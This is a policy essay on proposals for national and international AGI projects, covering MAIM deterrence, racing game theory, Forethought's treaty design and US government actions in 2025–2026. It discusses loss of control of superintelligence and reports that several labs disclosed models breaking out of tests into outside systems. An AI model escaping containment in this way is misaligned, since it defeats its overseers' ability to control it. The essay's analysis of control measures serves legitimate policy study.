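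None of this involves a joint laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a CERN for AI as a less popular version of the monopoly strategy, because it would also put one project in charge, and they compare it to the Baruch Plan. They say little else against it. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and hope that growing wealth will improve relations enough for countries to supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and negotiate how to share the benefits. This would resemble an international project, but they don't say who would own it.

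### The critics and the reply

Several critics thought MAIM would fail, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered them that September.

One criticism is that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, 2025) argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of a fully autonomous recursion is itself a red line, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid.

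The power grid is an easy example because everyone can see when it goes down. AI research is becoming automated gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory had crossed the line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to building AI.

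A second group of critics worried that states would not see their rivals' progress clearly. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues warned that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden advance could catch a rival off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but say they arise in any race for superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would reduce the dangers through inspections and agreed steps of escalation.

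This is a fair answer only if states accept the inspections. Satellites can show a rival where a data center is, but not whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. Without inspectors, the rival wouldn't know whether it needed to attack.

The most damaging criticism is that sabotage may not deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), argued that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, where both sides can count on retaliation and know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither, since its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

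Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project takes money and time that would otherwise go into research, and a state that goes ahead despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would keep racing once it understood what its rivals were prepared to do. But that doubt is justified only if rivals can credibly threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which is much of what the critics dispute.

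They compare this kind of preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and are unsure whether cyberattacks alone would work. They think a strike would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. MAIM may therefore be weakest early on, when sabotage could do most to prevent a race, and strongest in a crisis.

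### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, without relying on sabotage as a policy. They accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should not want to race.

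If China understands what superintelligence would do, it has reason to stop the American project by force. If it were unaware of the stakes, the United States would avoid this danger but would also have no rival to race. The project would be too large to hide. China might hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither country could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Espionage poses a similar dilemma, because Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the work, while preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

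The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that it would be both more likely and worse if AI could give one state a decisive advantage, as the case for a race assumes. A state could pull far ahead only if AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance. Sudden improvement would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. And a system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it.

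A third danger is that, if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. As a safeguard, Aschenbrenner relies partly on officers refusing illegal orders. A superintelligence would refuse such orders only if its builders had designed it to, and a secret race would leave them little time to decide which orders it should refuse.

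These arguments depend on whether superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that it could. If he is right, countries have less reason to race, but also less reason to attack a country that does.

### Racing as a game

Supporters of a race can accept all three dangers and still argue that restraint is impossible because each side would cheat. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Either outcome would be disastrous, so a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

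They believe the situation is nevertheless a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained too. Some made-up payoffs show what separates the two. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5p |
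| **US races** | 5p, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races alone gets 5 if it finishes without a war, successful sabotage, a loss of control or a collapse of its own political system, and nothing otherwise. If the probability that it avoids all four is p, racing is worth 5p on average.

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 for holding back and 5p for racing, so holding back is better when p is below 0.8. The same is true for China, so below 0.8 neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. Above 0.8, each side gains by breaking it, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If China races, the United States gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, so mutual racing is stable at any value of p.

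Even a state with a 90 percent chance of surviving each of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers falls short of a value of 0.8, because its chance of surviving all three is 73 percent if the dangers are independent.

Even when p is below 0.8, a state will hold back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 5pq + (1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is greater than 1 / (5 − 5p). A state needs to be more than 25 percent sure of its rival when p is 0.2, 40 percent when p is 0.5, and 67 percent when p is 0.7. Katzke and Futerman's example, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind, requires only 11 percent. Their claim that verification could be far from perfect is sensitive to the values chosen for p and the payoffs.

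The dispute is thus partly about p and partly about trust. MAIM is meant to lower p. If a state would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of success, and its rivals' sabotage works 30 percent of the time, p falls to 63 percent and mutual restraint becomes stable. This helps only if leaders believe the threat of sabotage, and critics doubt that they would. Inspections would raise q. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that outsiders could see and tell apart from civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

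Katzke and Futerman also expect the fear of war to be enough to enforce an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are closer to Katzke and Futerman. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The game gives both sides 1 if both race, which leaves out one of the racers' main beliefs. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to win such a race and come out far ahead. An American government that valued a two-sided race at more than 4 would prefer it to mutual restraint. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with about seven times the compute. That lead makes an American win more likely, but it leaves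 little time for safety work, and theft could shorten it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is a reason for Americans to put q higher than the commission's warnings imply.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner also favors a national program because it would end competition among American companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, agrees that merging the companies would stop them from racing one another, but finds the effect on the race with China less clear. Pooled compute and talent could lengthen the American lead and leave room for caution, but China might see a merged project as a greater threat and speed up.

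Forethought's researchers were also unsure about security, because officials would have fewer places to protect but the project would be a more valuable target.

They worried most about power. Competing companies have to offer customers good terms, and no single one controls the technology. A merged project would face no such competition, and its close ties to the government would weaken an outside check on it. Their best guess was that centralizing would do more harm than good for this reason, though they stressed that they were very uncertain. They recommended work that would help whether there was one project or several, and did not accept that a merger was inevitable.

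This gives some support to a program like the commission's, which would have paid several companies without merging them, though it would still have encouraged a race with China.

### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

By 2026 the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was common in Washington, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that it was misdirecting policy. She wants the government to have the time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. She compares the president of the United States, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions of people. The analogy works in that each has enormous responsibility, but it fails because AI models are released to the public for general use, as nuclear weapons never have been. A launch does its damage within half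 an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when many people use it for their own ends.

Her comparison creates a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the government to command superintelligence as it commands nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Most Americans dislike this arrangement, according to polling Gibbons cites, and some members of Congress want to limit it. A national program on this model could move decisions about using superintelligence from a company's chief executive to the president without adding anyone who could refuse.

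The historian Adam Tooze objects to the analogy for another reason in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI Race Is Not Today's 'Manhattan Project'"). AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, so he thinks comparing it to Los Alamos sanitizes the danger.

### Which objections apply to an international project

How far the objection about rivals applies to an international project depends on which countries join. Brundage would start with American allies, and the CFG laboratory would have neither the United States nor China among its founders. If either project came close to superintelligence, China would have the same reasons to fear it as it would an American project. MAGIC, which is meant to include both powers, would remove much of that fear, but a country outside the project, or a member with little influence, might not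 trust the others. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war to being left behind for good.

An international site would be as visible as a national one, but this would matter less if the states most able to attack it were members. Staff from partner governments would make its secrets harder to keep, as they did at Los Alamos. A member could also run a secret project at home, so a joint laboratory would still need the inspections that Katzke and Futerman want for an agreement not to race.

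Shared ownership wouldn't make superintelligence easier to control either. It would help only if the members, having no close rival, chose to go slowly. As for the concentration of power, several governments could check one another in a way that a single president and a merged company could not. But if their laboratory had a world monopoly, nobody outside the project could check them.

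## What governments did, and the international project reconsidered, 2025 to 2026

On February 28, 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he told reporters, naming China as the competitor. Wright wanted far more electricity for AI and thought the government should help industry "run fast and hard", but WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station, reported no plan for a government AGI laboratory. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Wright on the visit. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes an event that day where scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

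### The Genesis Mission

In an executive order of November 24, 2025, President Trump called for a national effort, the Genesis Mission, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to build a platform that connects its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular scientific fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 suitable problems and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

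The order provided no money. On July 22, 2026, more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Their goals include treating childhood cancer, running the power grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reported at least $800 million more from partners.

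The department also chose its first 278 projects that day. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection opens negotiations but doesn't guarantee funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, counts more than 5,000 applications. It reports that the first phase lasts nine months and that perhaps one project in ten will reach the second. It also says some scientists think this pace is too fast for basic research.

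The order never mentions AGI, and none of this amounts to a program to build it. A model that predicts how a battery material will behave can be very useful even if it can do nothing else. The mission's researchers will rely largely on companies for general-purpose models. The Genesis Mission spreads grants across hundreds of teams, whereas a crash program would use most of its chips for a few enormous training runs. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4 percent of the $122 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

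The mission could still contribute to AGI indirectly. Agents that automate laboratory work might also help automate AI research, and the government could use the same supercomputers to train general models. But the mission would need a different goal and many more chips.

New official vocabulary makes the Genesis Mission sound closer to AGI than it is. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now presents the mission as "SI-for-Science" and announces a race for "Super Intelligence", meaning AI of any kind.

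### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon came closer than the Energy Department to taking control of a leading model. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems.

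The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that its powers are much firmer for some demands than for others:

- The government can clearly put its own orders for an existing product ahead of other customers' orders.
- It can arguably make Anthropic sell Claude without the usage restrictions. The model would be the same, though Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells.
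- It would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks like an order for a new product, which the law doesn't clearly authorize, and it might also violate the company's right to free speech.

If Rozenshtein is right, the act would help a national program get chips first and might let the government dictate how it used a model. It would be a weak legal basis for ordering companies to build AGI, and a weaker one for merging them. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would probably need the companies' consent or a new law.

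Anthropic kept its restrictions. Amodei said on February 26 that, as far as the company knew, the restrictions had not hindered the military's use of its models, according to DW. The Pentagon then carried out its other threat, the supply-chain designation. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon had pushed away a laboratory so good that a government assembling a Manhattan Project would want it inside.

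### The accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

Four days after the ruling, Amodei was at the White House to sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
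2. an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
3. an outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the company's board

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's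 *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say at the launch what powers the task force would have. Having an intelligence chief in charge suggests a concern with security, but the announcement does not give him a laboratory or control of anyone's chips.

### What became of the commission's recommendation

Congress does not appear to have created or funded the AGI program that the US-China commission recommended in 2024. The president launched the Genesis Mission, which has a different purpose. In the defense authorization act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee that would study advanced AI, including AGI, and plan for AGI but not build it.

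The commission's emphasis also changed. In the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the main proposal on AI chips is about keeping them from China. Exporters would have to make advanced chips trackable, and Chinese customers could rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. The main national goal was now "Quantum First", American leadership in quantum computing by 2030. The commission presumed that China was racing toward code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work. That presumption is open to the same objection as Kuiken's warning about AGI. Another recommendation, on technology competition with China, is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it deals with AGI.

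In August 2026 Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which cited Reuters. The commission issued its next annual report on November 18. According to Radio Free Asia (2026), the report makes 30 recommendations and is mainly concerned with AI, chips and data security. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the layers of technology behind AI and China's use of data as an economic and military asset.

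### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which could still happen. But by December 2026, the US government had not publicly merged the laboratories, moved their researchers to a secure site or asked Congress for trillions of dollars. The companies were still raising private money. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A secret program is possible, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner described would be hard to hide.

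Something like the frightening demonstration he thought would change minds in Washington has already happened. Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into outside systems. The government responded by asking the companies to police themselves. A worse incident might change that, but the response so far is evidence against his view that a serious scare would naturally lead to a government project.

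The other trigger Aschenbrenner imagined was the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading laboratory. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee recommended punishing the extraction and building an American alternative to China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Aschenbrenner would have kept the best American weights secret, so even a Congress worried about theft might not choose the kind of project he proposed.

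He was right that the government would come to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the threat to Anthropic shows that officials will consider compulsion. But they have used that pressure to get better terms as a customer, which is far from running the project themselves.

### Europe, China and the calls for cooperation

The European Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" without building the laboratory that the CFG designed. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission compared these to CERN because scientists and smaller companies would share them, but users would still train their own models. In November 2025 it launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that connects researchers, data and compute for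 AI in science. The pilot's budget was €107 million, about 0.3% of the CFG's €31.5 billion estimate. A Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025 to bring European companies and researchers together on advanced models, is closer to the CFG's idea.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause in building larger models if every other company agreed. He said he had always hoped that the best minds would take the last steps to AGI together, in an "international CERN equivalent". In the same reply, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter, he admitted that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be no use and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that the offer was easy to make because nobody expected the others to accept. The collaboration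 Hassabis described would also start only at the end of the race, when companies would have the most to lose by sharing and governments would have little time to agree on who was in charge.

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising some outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither the Paris Call nor the framework Guterres proposed would create a joint laboratory.

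China has also called for cooperation without proposing to build AGI jointly. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. The organization would give China influence over how other countries govern AI without restricting its own laboratories.

### Forethought's plan for an international project

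Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further than any of these governments, with a draft treaty that specifies members, shares and votes. Its author tentatively favors such a project but presents the note as unfinished work. The main purpose is to have a good design ready in case a crisis suddenly makes politicians want one. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts, a higher bar than many people use.

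An international project with a temporary monopoly could slow down while AI was improving fastest, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The project could also hold back dangerous uses and would have fewer copies of the model weights to protect. Most importantly, no single country would control superintelligence. Democratic partners would demand checks on one another because each would fear losing power, and a group of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one member.

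Forethought's main worries are that the arrangement would be unprecedented, that a bureaucracy would make poor decisions, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. The author has since become more hesitant. A monopoly has fewer benefits if AI's self-improvement proves fairly modest, or if companies solve the control problem because customers want reliable products.

**Members.** The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

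Forethought expects the United States to join because its partners could share the cost and supply talent and chipmaking equipment. These partners could also threaten to withhold that equipment or to build a rival project together, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought concedes that such threats seem unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed superintelligence was close. It thinks governments are more likely to believe that AI will matter about as much as electricity did.

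**Votes and benefits.** The model is Intelsat, a consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 percent of Intelsat, and votes in the AGI project would likewise follow investment:

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
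| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a company to build AGI or releasing a model, would need two-thirds. The United States could block these, since everyone else together would have 48 percent. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision, so the United States would need nearly all the other founders or support from outside the group.

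But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 78, or two-thirds, and could make major decisions by itself. In Forethought's summary of the plan, those decisions also require the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this. The draft treaty omits that condition, which makes the promise that no single country will be in control much weaker.

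Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would still receive some of the profits and could buy access to the project's models. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI. These terms resemble Aschenbrenner's offer to non-members, except that his coalition would keep all the votes.

These terms are provisional, and the members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might need its partners much less than it did when they signed, so they would be unwise to count on better terms.

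The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would ban any other training run above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved it and could verify that the new model would not meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it. Companies that weren't hired could keep developing smaller models and buy shares in the project, but they couldn't compete to build AGI.

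The treaty requires security strong enough to stop even state hackers from stealing the models, and it puts half the compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought's accompanying plan adds two safeguards that are not in the treaty text. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among those countries.

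Forethought suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing, which the founders could use to share the key to the encrypted weights so that no government could unlock a stored copy alone. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Suppose the secret is 5 and the line is y = 5 + 3x. One holder gets the point (1, 8) and another gets (2, 11). Together they can draw the line and find the 5. Either one alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a curve of degree five instead of a line, any six holders could recover the secret, but no fewer.

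This protects the weights in storage but not in use, because the chips have to decrypt a model to run it. A government that controlled a data center might be able to copy the model there, and half the chips would be in the United States. The kill switches would let a small partner stop the project even though it lacked the votes to do so, but they couldn't destroy a copy that someone had already taken. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. Its fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

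### Inspectors before a laboratory?

Some campaigners for AI regulation argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They said the versions politicians might fund are catch-up laboratories, which would stay behind the leading companies and do little for safety. They thought a merger of those companies combined with a pause would help, but that the companies' leaders would never agree to it. They also argued that the world mainly lacks the political will to set limits and a way to enforce them, rather than research.

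They would therefore start with a treaty on "red lines" that no developer may cross. An inspection body would follow, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The idea has support from leaders of companies that would be inspected. Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for something like the IAEA, and Amodei has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement.

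Europe's record so far supports the first part of this argument, since the Commission has funded data centers and science while the race among American companies continues. The nuclear precedent gives less support to the idea that a treaty should come first, because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature.

The best defense of a joint laboratory is that it would give countries a reason to hold back, whereas inspections can only show whether they are doing so. A government that gives up its own AGI project needs some assurance that it won't be at the mercy of whoever builds AGI, and a share of the laboratory's votes and profits would provide it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons, although it let five states keep theirs. A permanent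 ban would avoid the problem of who builds AGI, but only while every country capable of building it still wanted the ban.

This reply supports an international project but doesn't show that it should come first. Forethought's treaty depends on members obeying a compute limit, which inspectors would need to check. Governments could set up the inspections without first agreeing on who owns AGI, how to divide the votes or which company gets the contract. They would also lose less if they later abandoned the laboratory, because the inspectors would be just as useful for policing a pause. China in particular would find mutual inspections easier to accept than a minority stake in a project where the United States has 52 percent of the votes.
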